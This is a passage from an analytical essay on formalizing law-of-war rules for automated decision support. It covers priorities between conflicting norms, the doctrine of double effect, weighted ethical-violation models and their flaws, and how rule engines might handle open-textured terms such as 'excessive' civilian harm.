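The Constitution is the higher source, so m1 supports r22 > r23. Law 91 is more specific, so m2 supports r23 > r22. Law 91 is also later than the Constitution, which took effect in 1948, so m3 also supports r23 > r22. Accepting all three results would make each rule stronger than the other, and the superiority relation must not contain such a cycle.

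The solution is to treat a priority like any other defeasible conclusion and to rank the meta-rules as well. Zurek takes the usual order from legal theory, in which the higher source comes before the more specific rule, and the more specific rule before the later one:

```
m1 > m2,   m1 > m3,   m2 > m3
```

1. Rule m1 supports r22 > r23.
2. Rules m2 and m3 both oppose it, but m1 is stronger than either. Their number makes no difference.
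3. With r22 > r23 established, r22 defeats r23, and the engine derives `[F] admit(charlie)`.

Bob's argument amounts to replacing m1 > m2 with m2 > m1. The engine then derives r23 > r22 and concludes that the army may admit Charlie. Bob's position has some support, since Zurek reports that a more specific statute sometimes counts as an exception to a constitutional norm, and that the legal literature is unclear about when. The engine can show that the whole case depends on this one ranking, but it can't determine which ranking is right.

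If no change to the priorities would alter the answer, a legal adviser needn't spend time arguing about them. Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether a change to the superiority relation can produce a desired conclusion is NP-complete in general. A program can try all the possibilities for a dozen rules, but for a whole manual it would have to consider only the rules that bear on the question.

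### Conflicts that disappear on inspection

Some apparent conflicts don't require ranking one rule above another. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) study a stream of instructions that may contradict each other. They record each instruction with a behaviour, a context, a time and a label of obligatory, optional or impermissible.

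In the calculus, specific behaviours inherit prohibitions from general ones, so a ban on driving is also a ban on driving trucks. Obligations pass from the specific behaviour to the general one, so a soldier who must drive a truck must drive. They don't pass the other way, because a soldier who must drive can comply by driving a jeep. Each of these inferences is a default that a contrary instruction can block.

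They prove twelve theorems about instructions that concern the same behaviour, a behaviour and a special case of it, or behaviours that partly overlap. The table restates four of them, with military orders in place of the paper's kitchen examples.

| Orders | Result |
|---|---|
| "Drive tonight", then "Do not drive tonight" | The later order prevails |
| "Do not drive tonight", then "Drive the wounded to hospital tonight" | The later order makes an exception to the ban |
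| "Drive the wounded to hospital tonight", then "Do not drive tonight" | The ban prevails and the wounded stay |
| "Report your position" and "Do not report it by radio", in either order | Both orders stand, and the soldier reports another way |

Many systems would settle the last pair by *lex specialis*, since the ban on radio reports is the more specific order. Olson and colleagues call that maxim a "red herring". The soldier can obey both orders by sending a runner, so the ban holds without any rule that favors specific orders. When two orders do conflict, which one prevails depends on when they were given.

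This is convincing for instructions from one person, but it doesn't make m2 redundant for legal texts. The theorems that settle a real conflict all assume that one norm came later. Rule r1, on surrendered enemies, and rule r4, on surrendered enemies who open fire again, come from the same treaty article and have the same date. Zurek points out that *lex specialis* can settle conflicts within one legal act, where both rules have the same source and date.

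The two approaches also give different results for the wounded in the third row. Under Zurek's ordering, the evacuation order survives a later general ban because it is more specific. In Olson and colleagues' calculus, the ban removes it. The right answer depends on whether the commander had the wounded in mind when issuing the ban, and neither formalism contains that information. The calculus also has no ranking of authorities, so a lieutenant's later order could cancel a duty to evacuate that came from the Geneva Conventions. Olson and colleagues considered only one set of norms at a time and left merging norms from different people and institutions for later work.

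### The doctrine of double effect

Ranking norms helps less when one act does both good and harm. The doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle for such acts, roughly allows an act with a harmful side effect if the agent doesn't intend the harm or use it as a means, and if the good sufficiently outweighs the harm. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord formalized the doctrine in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), using the deontic cognitive event calculus.

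In the simplified formulas below, agent a considers action α at time t in situation σ. Γ is the agent's background knowledge, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". The function μ gives the value of an effect f at time y, and H is how far ahead the agent looks. The symbol I means "intends" and ▷ means "is a means to".

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| 1. The action is not forbidden | `Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))` |
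| 2. The net benefit up to H exceeds a threshold γ | `Γ ⊢ Σy ( Σ μ(f, y) for effects started − Σ μ(f, y) for effects ended ) > γ` |
| 3a. The agent intends at least one good effect | `Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(good, y))` |
| 3b. The agent intends no bad effect | `Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(bad, y))` |
| 4. No bad effect is a means to a good one | `Γ ⊢ ¬( Holds(bad, t1) ▷ Holds(good, t2) )` |
| 5. The agent would rather not have to act | Not formalized |

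Condition 1 has an extra ¬ before the O in the paper, which would reverse its meaning, so the table follows the condition's wording instead. Condition 5 is missing because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to compute.

To test whether a harm is a means, the program removes everything in its knowledge that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means to it. Suppose a pilot bombs an ammunition depot and the blast kills a family next door. When the program removes the family, the depot still blows up, so their deaths are a side effect. If the pilot instead bombs the family's street to frighten the government into surrendering, the surrender no longer follows once the program removes the residents. Their deaths are therefore a means, and the attack fails condition 4.

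Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Each death counted as −1 and the threshold was 0.5. The program allowed the switch and rejected the push, as the doctrine should. The push failed only condition 4. Each simulation used about 40 formulas and took roughly a second or less. Checking the conditions for both cases took about another second in total.

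Two small cases show that the definitions can run on a computer, but not that the program would judge a real attack well. The test for means goes wrong when the good and bad effects involve the same object. For example, an enemy column and local farmers might both use a bridge. If the program removes the bridge to test the harm to the farmers, the harm to the column disappears too. The farmers' loss then looks like a means of harming the column, so the doctrine forbids the attack, however large the military gain. The paper acknowledges that its definition gives unintuitive results when the effects share objects.

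The user also has to make most of the difficult judgments, which include putting a number on every effect, choosing the threshold and the time horizon, and entering the prohibitions. In the trolley tests, even the duty to save the two people was an input, and the program derived the agent's intention from it. If the program is checking another system, that system has to reveal its intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it impossible to verify the intentions of a complete black box, because a checker that asked for them would have to rely on an honest answer.

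A commander rarely knows how many people are in a building, but the 2017 formalization cannot handle uncertainty. A companion paper, *Strength Factors* (2017), presents a system for handling uncertainty in a logic of the same family.

### What to do with an unresolved conflict

When the priorities don't settle a conflict, the engine can report the arguments on both sides. Sartor, in *Argumentation in AI and law*, calls an argument justified if it succeeds under every consistent way of accepting and rejecting the arguments, merely defensible if it succeeds under only some, and rejected if it succeeds under none. Without the priority r1 > r3, the arguments for and against attacking the surrendered soldier k are both merely defensible. If a lawyer adds an argument that r1 is an exception to r3, the argument against attacking becomes justified and the argument for attacking is rejected.

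Reporting both sides can still produce a firm answer when both lead to the same conclusion. In one of Sartor's examples, nobody can tell whether a driver was doing 80 or 90 kilometres an hour, but the fine is the same either way. Likewise, if one scout reports that a building is a clinic and another that it is a school, and neither sees any military use, an attacker may not target it whichever scout is right.

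Defeasible logic normally draws no conclusion from an unresolved conflict between rules, so a weapon that requires strong permission will hold its fire. This isn't a neutral outcome, because the platoon under mortar fire stays under fire if the engine gives no answer. *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, by Governatori and Mullins, considers, among other questions, whether a logic should derive a permission from two conflicting norms.

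The engine can also refer the conflict to a person if there is time and someone with the authority to decide is available. It should send the two rules, their sources and the facts that made them apply, so that the person can see whether the conflict calls for a new priority or comes from a wrong fact. The decision can then go into the rule base as a new priority. Courts do something similar, and Prakken and Sartor describe how a precedent can be encoded as a ranking of the rules on each side. But a legal adviser's ruling on one attack may depend on details that nobody wrote down, so the new priority should apply only to cases that share the recorded facts until someone with more authority extends it.

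Coalition partners could keep their norms separate. Benzmüller and colleagues give the example of a smart home in which each stakeholder has a set of norms, and the software looks for an agreement between them when a moral dilemma arises. A coalition planner could similarly look for a plan that every partner's rules allow.

### Do fixed priorities decide moral questions too early?

A priority such as r21 > r20, written by someone who never saw the compound, would require every commander to verify the target before silencing the mortars, whether verification takes a minute or an hour and whether the compound holds one family or none. Zurek concedes that it is hard to say in advance that one rule is always stronger than another, because this usually depends on circumstances that are sometimes difficult to express.

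The usual argument for writing priorities down is that someone will rank the duties anyway. A commander who has to choose between two duties will rank them somehow, perhaps by habit or by what the last commander did, and nobody can examine that ranking beforehand. Similarly, a program that checks its rules in order and stops at the first match gives priority to whichever rule the programmer happened to put first. A written priority at least lets a lawyer object before anyone acts on it.

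That reply shows why priorities should be visible, but not that they should be fixed. Many should be, because the law has already settled the conflict. A soldier may not shoot a prisoner even if a sergeant orders it, and reopening the question in each case would defeat the purpose of the rule. But where the law leaves the choice to the commander's judgement, as it largely does with the mortars, a fixed priority takes that discretion away.

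Conditional priorities are a compromise. Prakken and Sartor helped develop logics in which the engine derives priorities from the facts, so an engineer could write that r21 outranks r20 only if the platoon has cover. Someone still chooses that condition in advance, but the choice is narrower and easier to defend. Priorities may also matter less than they seem to in this debate. Prakken and Sartor think that exceptions and hierarchies in legislation usually give a clear result, and that legal conflicts arise more often from different interpretations of a norm than from competing norms. In the mortar case, whether there is a dilemma depends on what counts as "feasible".

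## Weighing principles instead of applying rules

Ranking one duty above another gives the same answer no matter how slight one breach is and how grave the other. Some researchers have replaced the ranking with numbers. Each principle gets a weight, each plan gets a score for how far it violates each principle, and the plan with the lower total is ethically preferable. *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making* (Reed, Petty and colleagues, 2016) presents such a system for military use, the Relative Ethical Violation model. It compares two courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses between, and leaves military effectiveness and logistics to the rest of the staff's analysis.

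### Where the four principles came from

The team drew principles from four sources:

- The philosopher W. D. Ross's list of general duties, such as keeping promises, repairing past wrongs and not harming others.
- The four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice.
- An American law-of-war guide, the 2012 edition of the Army legal school's teaching deskbook.
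- Just war theory, the tradition of thought on when and how war can be morally right, in the version that the Catholic Church teaches in its Catechism.

They grouped principles that meant roughly the same thing, which left eleven. Ross and medical ethics each had a weight of 1, while the guide and just war theory each had 2 because they deal specifically with war. A principle's score was the sum of the weights of the sources that contained it, so the maximum was 6. To enter the model, a principle had to score more than half of that, which meant at least 4. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a weight of 1 for every source, so the maximum is 4 and a principle needs at least 3.

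| Principle | Published score (4 to pass) | Score with equal weights (3 to pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian non-maleficence | 6 | 4 |
| Proportionality | 5 | 3 |
| Necessity | 4 | 2 |
| Prospect of success | 4 | 2 |
| Proper authority | 3 | 2 |
| Beneficence | 2 | 2 |
| Combatant non-maleficence | 2 | 2 |
| Fidelity, self-improvement, reparation, gratitude | 1 each | 1 each |

With equal weights, only civilian non-maleficence and proportionality pass. Necessity and prospect of success pass only because the two military sources have double weight.

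Double weight is harder to defend because those two sources are not independent. Reed and colleagues describe just war theory as a primary driver of the American guide. In the guide, the Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School lists "probability of success" and "last resort" in a chapter on history, as principles of just war theory. The scoring therefore counted one tradition twice, and did so inconsistently. The school's list of just war principles begins with proper authority, but the scoring credits authority to only one of the two military sources. Crediting it to both would have given authority 5 points, more than necessity, and a place in the model.

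A bigger problem is that "last resort" and "prospect of success" belong to the decision to go to war. The school lists both under that heading, as does a 2017 text for officers from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher. A government can ask whether it has tried every peaceful alternative before it starts a war, but a captain choosing between two ways into a village can't reopen that question. The model's principle of necessity combines the two levels, since it requires both that an action be militarily necessary and that attempts at a peaceful resolution have failed. The school warns in a footnote that necessity and proportionality mean different things in the decision to go to war and in the choice of targets.

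The model's version of proportionality forbids causing far more damage than the enemy's aggression did. The law of war instead weighs civilian harm against military advantage, so a plan can be disproportionate under one test but not the other.

### The formula and its sign

For two plans A and B, the published formula is:

```
ΔV = Σ (vBj − vAj) · wj
```

Here vAj is the extent to which plan A violates principle j, vBj is the same for plan B, and wj is the weight of principle j. The sum runs over the four principles. Under the published decision rule, the model suggests A if ΔV is below zero, B if it is above zero, and neither if it is zero.

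One test scenario, about a border dispute, shows how this works. Troops from a country called Purple have seized a village in a province held by its neighbour, Green, and won't let the inhabitants leave. Green can retake the village with a ground assault, which would cause about 700 civilian and 65 military casualties. Or it can bomb a large base across the border, which would force the troops in the village to withdraw. The air strike would cause about 5,000 military casualties and damage or destroy ten historical landmarks and five utility plants. It would cause no civilian casualties, because Purple has already evacuated the area.

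Reed and colleagues label the ground assault (A) as a violation of civilian non-maleficence and the air strike (B) as a violation of proportionality. Their final weights were 1.00 for civilian non-maleficence, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for prospect of success. If 1 stands for a violation and 0 for none, the sum is:

```
ΔV = (0 − 1)·1.00 + (0 − 0)·0.65 + (1 − 0)·0.25 + (0 − 0)·0.00  =  −0.75
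```

The result is below zero, so the published rule suggests the ground assault, although that plan violates the principle with four times the weight. The rule contradicts the formula, which subtracts A's violations from B's, so a negative result means A is the worse plan. Anyone who implements the model has to reverse either the subtraction or the rule, and the corrected model suggests the air strike. The article doesn't report whether the team's software had the same error, but the weights make sense as measures of importance only if it didn't.

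A lawyer might also dispute the labels. Enemy soldiers don't count as civilian harm in the law of war's proportionality test, so the 5,000 military casualties wouldn't make the air strike disproportionate, though damage to landmarks and utilities could. The 700 civilian casualties for one village look like the more serious problem under that test.

Reed and colleagues defend such a simple formula by citing the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that people are good at choosing the factors that matter but bad at combining them, and that a plain weighted sum often does better. In one of Dawes's studies, a sum based on grades and test scores predicted how professors would rate their students. Those predictions could be checked against the professors' ratings, whereas an ethical judgement about a military plan can be checked only against what other people think.

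### The survey and its results

The team therefore ran an online survey with six fictional scenarios, loosely based on real events during or after the Second World War. Each scenario set two of the four principles against each other, and together the six covered every pair. Participants rated which of two plans was ethically preferable on a five-point scale with "neither" in the middle. The software shuffled the scenarios and plans and named the countries after random colours, excluding red and blue because of their military associations.

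The 141 participants were 51 military experts, 35 humanities experts and 55 non-experts. They classified themselves, and the categories were broad. Government civilians counted as military experts, and social workers as humanities experts.

To find the weights, the team tried 625 combinations and then about 100 small variations on the best one. For each combination, they repeatedly split the 86 experts at random into two halves and measured how well the model, the other half of the experts and the remaining groups agreed with the first half. Two raters agreed on a scenario if they favoured the same plan, however strongly, or if both chose "neither". The measure of agreement was:

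```
γ = (agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements)
```

Every group scored below zero, but this doesn't necessarily mean they did worse than chance. With three possible outcomes, even random answers disagree with the experts more often than they agree. The scores are easier to read as percentages, where (1 + γ)/2 is the share of comparisons in which a rater agreed with the experts.

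| Rater | γ | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | −0.065 | 46.8% |
| Metric of Evil (an earlier model), recalibrated | −0.244 | 37.8% |
| Military experts | −0.246 | 37.7% |
| All experts | −0.252 | 37.4% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | −0.260 | 37.0% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36.4% |
| Model with only civilian non-maleficence | −0.378 | 31.1% |
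| Model with equal weights | −0.644 | 17.8% |

The experts agreed with each other only one percentage point more often than random answers agreed with them. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the experts disagreed greatly, and suggest that this may be because the scenarios were designed as dilemmas. This disagreement is the study's most important result for someone who wants to encode expert judgement, because the experts shared hardly any judgement on these cases.

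### What six scenarios can establish

The calibrated model agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other, but that doesn't make its judgement better than theirs. Suppose 60% of experts prefer one plan and 40% the other. A program that always gives the majority's answer agrees with 60% of them, while two experts picked at random agree only 52% of the time. Any model that learns the majority's answers has this advantage.

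The model also had an advantage because it was tested on the same scenarios used to set its weights. The random splits divided the experts into two halves, but both halves had answered the same six questions, and every expert's answers helped to choose the weights. The reported P-value, below 0.001 for the model's lead over the earlier one, comes from 1,000 such splits. Running more splits would make it smaller without adding any new answers. The result shows that some set of weights fits these answers better than the alternatives do. It is unknown whether the same weights would predict anyone's view of a seventh scenario.

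In every scenario, each plan violates exactly one principle, and the model's only input is which one. Its answer therefore depends only on which of the two weights is larger. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same six answers as 1.00, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.00. So the survey could establish at most the principles' order of importance, which is a list of priorities.

This affects two of the study's conclusions. Reed and colleagues say prospect of success seems "relatively irrelevant" to the experts because its weight came out at zero. But a weight of 0.20 would have fitted equally well, so the data show only that it ranked last. They also conclude that civilian harm doesn't overshadow the other principles. Yet in all three scenarios that involve civilian harm, the calibrated model (with the sign corrected) chooses the plan that avoids it. The version with only civilian non-maleficence makes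 the same choices in those scenarios. It scored worse because it could only output "neither" in the three scenarios where that principle wasn't at stake.

The participants may not have been weighing these principles, since they didn't see the labels. In the border scenario, both countries have nuclear weapons, and Purple is likely to see the air strike as a dangerous escalation. A participant who chose the ground assault might have been thinking about nuclear war. Another scenario labels unconditional surrender as a violation of necessity, though it is hard to see how surrendering could be an unnecessary use of force.

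A fairer test would use new scenarios in which each plan violates several principles to different degrees. Holding back one of the existing six wouldn't be enough. If the model learned from the other five that civilians rank above necessity and necessity above proportionality, it could predict the border case from that ordering. If the held-back scenario instead compared two neighbouring principles, such as civilian harm and necessity, the model couldn't work out their order from the other five.

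### The Metric of Evil

The earlier model in the table counted consequences instead of principles. It began as a US Army concept, which a university team in Alabama refined into what Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, call the Metric of Evil. "Evil" here means harm that someone intends or could anticipate. The user enters estimates for 27 consequences of each plan, such as deaths, refugees, ruined cultural sites and broken treaties, and the program adds them up:

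```
E = Σ ni^D · mi^F · wi
```

For each consequence i, ni is the amount of harm, mi is a number for how intentional it is, and wi is its weight. The exponent D controls how much each additional harm adds, and F controls how much intention matters. The full program also allows for the user's uncertainty about each estimate.

To set the weights, 35 experts compared the actions of the parties in historical cases such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's project page, *Metric of Evil*, one version matched expert opinion about as well as the human raters did, and the team called the concept "viable and practical". However, the best fit gave 90% of the total weight to the number of non-combatants killed, 7% to non-combatants captured or missing, and 3% to enemy soldiers captured or missing, leaving none for the other 24 consequences.

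These weights have some absurd effects. Enemy soldiers killed and major violations of international law both have a weight of zero, so a plan to take a hundred prisoners would score as more evil than a plan to shoot them. The best value of D was 0.5, which means taking the square root of each count, so killing 400 civilians scores only twice as high as killing 100. Reed and Jones caution that four cases and 35 experts don't support strong generalizations, and report that the developers declined to call the metric suitable for practical use.

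Reed and colleagues took the dominance of civilian deaths as a sign that counting consequences had missed something. One participant had asked how many casualties would be justified in defence of democracy, communism or the power of a warlord, and the metric could not represent that question. This was part of why they changed to principles. Their later study also recalibrated the metric on the six new scenarios, and the weight of civilian casualties fell to 51% while that of destroying the user's own utility plants rose from zero to about 40%. Weights that change this much with new cases and raters can't be a stable record of what military experts value.

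### What weights add, and what they can trade away

Unlike strict priorities, weights can still account for the degree of a violation and allow several lesser violations to outweigh a more serious one. Suppose Green finds a way to evacuate most of the village, and an analyst lowers the ground assault's violation of civilian non-maleficence from 1 to 0.2. The assault then scores 0.20 against 0.25 for the air strike, so the corrected model's suggestion changes to the assault. The change occurs at 0.25, and a commander could ask how close the plan is to that point. Similarly, a plan that fully violates both necessity and proportionality scores 0.90, which is worse than a plan that violates civilian non-maleficence to an extent of 0.8.

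Both depend on numbers the survey never tested. Reed and colleagues define v as the extent of a violation but give no scale for it, so nobody can check whether the evacuated village should score 0.2 or 0.4. They also point out that the weights are the same in every situation, although self-defence, for example, may matter more than justice in one case and less in another.

The same flexibility is dangerous where the law allows no exceptions. Suppose an officer proposes shelling a residential street to frighten a garrison into surrender. Few people live there, so an analyst enters 0.3 for civilian harm, and the plan scores 0.30. The alternative is a longer siege, which the analyst considers half unnecessary, and it scores 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325. Because lower scores are better, shelling the street ranks first in the corrected model. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, even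 to shorten a siege. Raising the weight of civilian harm doesn't fix this, because a lower number for the shelling or a higher one for the siege would restore the same ranking. Surrendered soldiers have even less protection. Combatant non-maleficence didn't pass the selection, so shooting them affects the score only if an analyst counts it under one of the other principles.

Reed and colleagues recognize that someone could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable plan. Manipulating the inputs would be harder to detect, since an analyst who wants a particular answer can score a violation 0.3 instead of 0.5 without changing the published weights.

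A safer design applies absolute prohibitions before any weighing. *A Value-Based Hierarchy of Objectives for Military Decision-Making* (Nelson, 1991), an Air Force master's thesis that represented trade-offs between military values as curves, included the idea of a minimum acceptable level for each value. In a rule base, the inference engine could remove every plan that breaks a prohibition such as r1, on surrendered enemies, and pass only the remaining plans to the weighted model. The order matters because the weighted model only compares plans, and, as Reed and Jones note, one action can be less evil than another and still be impermissible. Given two unlawful plans, the weighted model on its own would normally recommend one of them, but the engine would reject both and the staff would have to find a third.

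## Handling terms such as "excessive" and "feasible"

The engine can remove unlawful plans before weighing the rest only if it can identify them. For r1, that depends on facts such as whether a man has surrendered. Rule r15 is harder to apply because it forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and no single fact about an attack settles how much harm is excessive.

"Excessive" is an open-textured term, meaning its definition doesn't settle how it applies to new cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this problem in 1961. *Metis AI* (2026) recounts his view that a legal concept has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". Flattening an inhabited town to kill one sniper is clearly excessive, but killing several residents to destroy a large ammunition depot may or may not be.

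Open texture differs from ambiguity and from missing information. An ambiguous sentence has two or more meanings, like the order not to enter the hospital or fire on it unless fired upon, and whoever issued the order can say which one they intended. A drone or an informant may be able to supply missing information, such as how many people are asleep in a building. With an open-textured term such as "excessive", a commander can fully understand the rule, know exactly how many people are in the building, and still not know whether that is too many.

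Legislators often choose such terms on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that terms like "reasonable" and "fair" delegate discretion to the courts. In war, that discretion falls first to the commander. An engineer who replaces such a term with a precise definition takes over a decision that the drafters left to someone else.

### The proportionality rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, reprinted in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". To encode it, the engineer only has to define the premise of r15:

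```
c12:  expected_harm(x, h), anticipated_advantage(x, m), excessive(h, m)
                                    ⇒  excessive_civilian_harm(x)
```

The first two premises are fairly clear. Georgetown Law's *Introduction to IHL Series* explains that the test uses the viewpoint of a reasonable commander with only the information available before the strike. So h and m are estimates from that time, and the number of people who actually died doesn't matter. The decision then depends on the third premise, `excessive(h, m)`. Two engines with the same estimates and otherwise identical rules can give opposite answers if they define that predicate differently.

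The rule on precautions, in Article 57, has the same structure. Attackers must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm:

```
r24:  planning_attack(c), precaution(q), feasible(c, q)  ⇒  [O] take(c, q)
```

Chatham House (2018) notes that feasible precautions vary significantly, so an engineer can't simply replace the word "feasible" with a fixed list.

An imagined attack illustrates the options. An enemy ammunition depot, d, stands next to a block of flats and supplies the guns shelling a nearby town. If aircraft bomb it tonight, the staff expect 25 residents to die. By mid-morning, most residents will be out and the estimate falls to 8, but the enemy may have moved the shells. The engine must determine whether 25 deaths are excessive and whether waiting is feasible.

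### How far experts agree

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested whether experts agree on such cases. If they did, an engineer could ask a few of them and encode the answer. An earlier report on the same experiment, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), gives the design and figures. The 1,483 participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

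Each participant read about two wartime attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. Because people often confuse proportionality with necessity, the descriptions stated that the attacker could not gain the same advantage with less harm. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then chose one of four answers: the attack is permissible only if it endangers no civilians, permissible for almost any number of civilian deaths, permissible up to a number of deaths that the participant fills in, or "I can't say". Some participants first saw a version that mentioned 30 deaths, to test whether an arbitrary number would sway them.

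The table gives the median limit among the people who filled in a number, with the range of the middle half of their answers in brackets.

| Target | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 125 (50–500) | 50 (30–200) | 47.5 (10–100) |
| Small air base | 50 (15–100) | 50 (20–100) | 40 (12–100) |

Even the middle half of the academics' limits for the headquarters spans a factor of ten. Some very large answers raised the officers' average limit for the small air base to 30,888 deaths, while the median was 50.

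The experts understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average an individual academic or officer accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the principle requires. But they disagreed about where the limit lies. Neither an academic's field nor an officer's combat experience made any real difference to the answers. Nationality did matter, and Americans differed greatly from others in how far they agreed among themselves. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Israeli officers also tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers.

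Experts disagree less about particular plans than their limits suggest, though. Two people whose limits are 50 and 500 will both approve an attack that is expected to kill 25. At least three quarters of the academics and officers who gave a number would have allowed 25 deaths at the headquarters, but between a quarter and a half would have forbidden that many at the air base. An engineer could therefore use the experts' answers to judge some plans fairly clearly, but not others.

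The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* describes an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics each judged the proportionality of one of sixteen versions of a plan for a targeted killing. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) found that their judgments followed the legally relevant facts but were also correlated with their ideology. The disagreement among Reed and colleagues' experts over their six dilemmas was therefore not unique to that survey.

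### Asking a person

The simplest treatment leaves the judgement to the commander, who enters it as a fact. This is how the hospital rules handled "due" warnings. But if the commander hasn't looked at the question yet, r15 doesn't apply and a permission to attack the depot stands. The engineer can prevent this with the same device that protected hospitals from attack without warning:

```
c13:  expected_harm(x, h)       ⇒  ¬harm_assessed(x)
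c14:  commander_has_judged(x)   ⇒  harm_assessed(x)
r25:  ¬harm_assessed(x)         ⇒  [F] attack(x)

c14 > c13
```

Like r15, r25 has to outrank the permissions to attack. Now the engine forbids bombing d until the commander has answered.

The commander then makes the legal choice, as the law requires, and can use anything they know about that night. But the engine does not help with the hardest step, and the commander on the next shift might decide the same case differently.

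The engine can still check how the commander reached the answer. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that, for open-textured terms in general, software should verify that an argument covers every required factor, in the right order and with valid steps between them. For the depot, it could reject the commander's answer until the staff have estimated the deaths and considered waiting for morning. This fits the view of Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute, who concludes from the experts' disagreement that armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. Duties to estimate, consult, record and investigate are also much easier to write as rules than "excessive" is.

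### Using a number

A threshold is quicker. American forces have used one, the non-combatant casualty value, which is the number of expected civilian deaths at which a strike needs approval from the top. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, it was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. These numbers determined who had to approve a strike. They were not legal standards, and the difference is easy to lose in code:

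```
policy:   r26:  expected_deaths(x, n), n ≥ 30  ⇒  [O] refer_upward(x)

mistake:  c15:  expected_deaths(x, n), n ≥ 30  ⇒  excessive_civilian_harm(x)
```

Under c15, everyone gets the same answer and an auditor can check it in seconds, but the rule ignores military advantage. The 25 deaths at the depot are not excessive, and they still wouldn't be if the depot held only a single crate of rifle rounds. An attack expected to kill 31 people would be unlawful even if it ended the shelling of a whole city.

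Putting it back would require a limit on deaths per unit of military advantage, which has no unit. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who had hoped the experts could help find a coefficient for converting military value into permitted deaths, told the Israel Democracy Institute that nobody can say what it should be. Even counting the dead involves a legal choice. Provost and Wijenayake argue that harm to a child must weigh more than the same harm to an adult, so on their view a bare total of 25 deaths leaves out something the law requires.

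A threshold can also discourage people from looking for a better plan. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces the habit of quantifying such decisions to the Vietnam War and argues that attackers must exhaust the possible precautions before and while they weigh civilian harm against military advantage. A staff that sees an estimate of 25 and a limit of 30 may never ask whether waiting until morning would reduce the harm. Whoever set the limit has then made the legal choice, perhaps years earlier and for a different campaign.

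### Comparing with decided cases

Courts work out what open-textured terms mean case by case, and a program can use their decisions. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) does this for a rule of Dutch insolvency law. A symbolic solver runs the rules, and when it reaches an open-textured term, a language model compares the facts with earlier judgments that the system has retrieved. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) prompts a language model to extract a judge's reasons for applying a vague concept, such as why a particular place did or didn't count as a "dwelling".

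Suppose a tribunal held that 40 expected deaths were not excessive for a smaller depot than d. Unless something else distinguishes the cases, 25 deaths for d are not excessive either. If it held that 10 deaths were excessive for a larger depot, then 25 for d are excessive too. But if it allowed 15 deaths for a smaller depot, nothing follows about d, because both the harm and the advantage are greater for d.

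This method gives reasons that a lawyer can look up and dispute. But most new attacks won't closely match an earlier case, particularly since few judgments assess single attacks and armed forces rarely publish their own legal reviews. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* makes a similar point about vague clauses in general, that better retrieval doesn't solve the problem where no reference material exists. Hindsight may also affect the judgments, since a judge usually knows how many people died. With this method, the earlier judges make part of the legal choice, and whoever selected the cases and the features to compare makes the rest.

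### Keeping several readings

An engineer can keep several possible meanings of a vague term instead of picking one. *XAI-LAW* (2026), a tool for criminal law, does this with answer set programming. For example, the line between robbery and snatch theft depends on how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body. No objective measure of this exists, so the program produces one answer set for each level of closeness. If a photograph then shows a gap between the handbag and the victim's waist, a constraint removes the answer sets that are inconsistent with that gap.

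Assuming that the depot is worth about as much as the small air base, the engineer could take three limits for the depot from the officers' answers about the air base: 20 deaths (the lower quartile), 50 (the median) and 100 (the upper quartile).

| Plan | Expected deaths | Limit 20 | Limit 50 | Limit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb tonight | 25 | Excessive | Not excessive | Not excessive |
| Bomb at mid-morning | 8 | Not excessive | Not excessive | Not excessive |
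| Bomb tonight with larger bombs | 150 | Excessive | Excessive | Excessive |

This is useful because the engine can rule out the larger bombs and show the commander that waiting would take the attack out of the disputed range. Only tonight's attack with the smaller bombs needs a judgement about "excessive", but the commander must still decide whether waiting is feasible.

However, the engine gives no verdict on the disputed plan, and the result depends on which readings the engineer includes. Adding a reading with a limit of 10,000 would make almost every attack at least arguable. By selecting the readings, the engineer decides which cases count as disputed and are therefore left to the commander's legal judgment.

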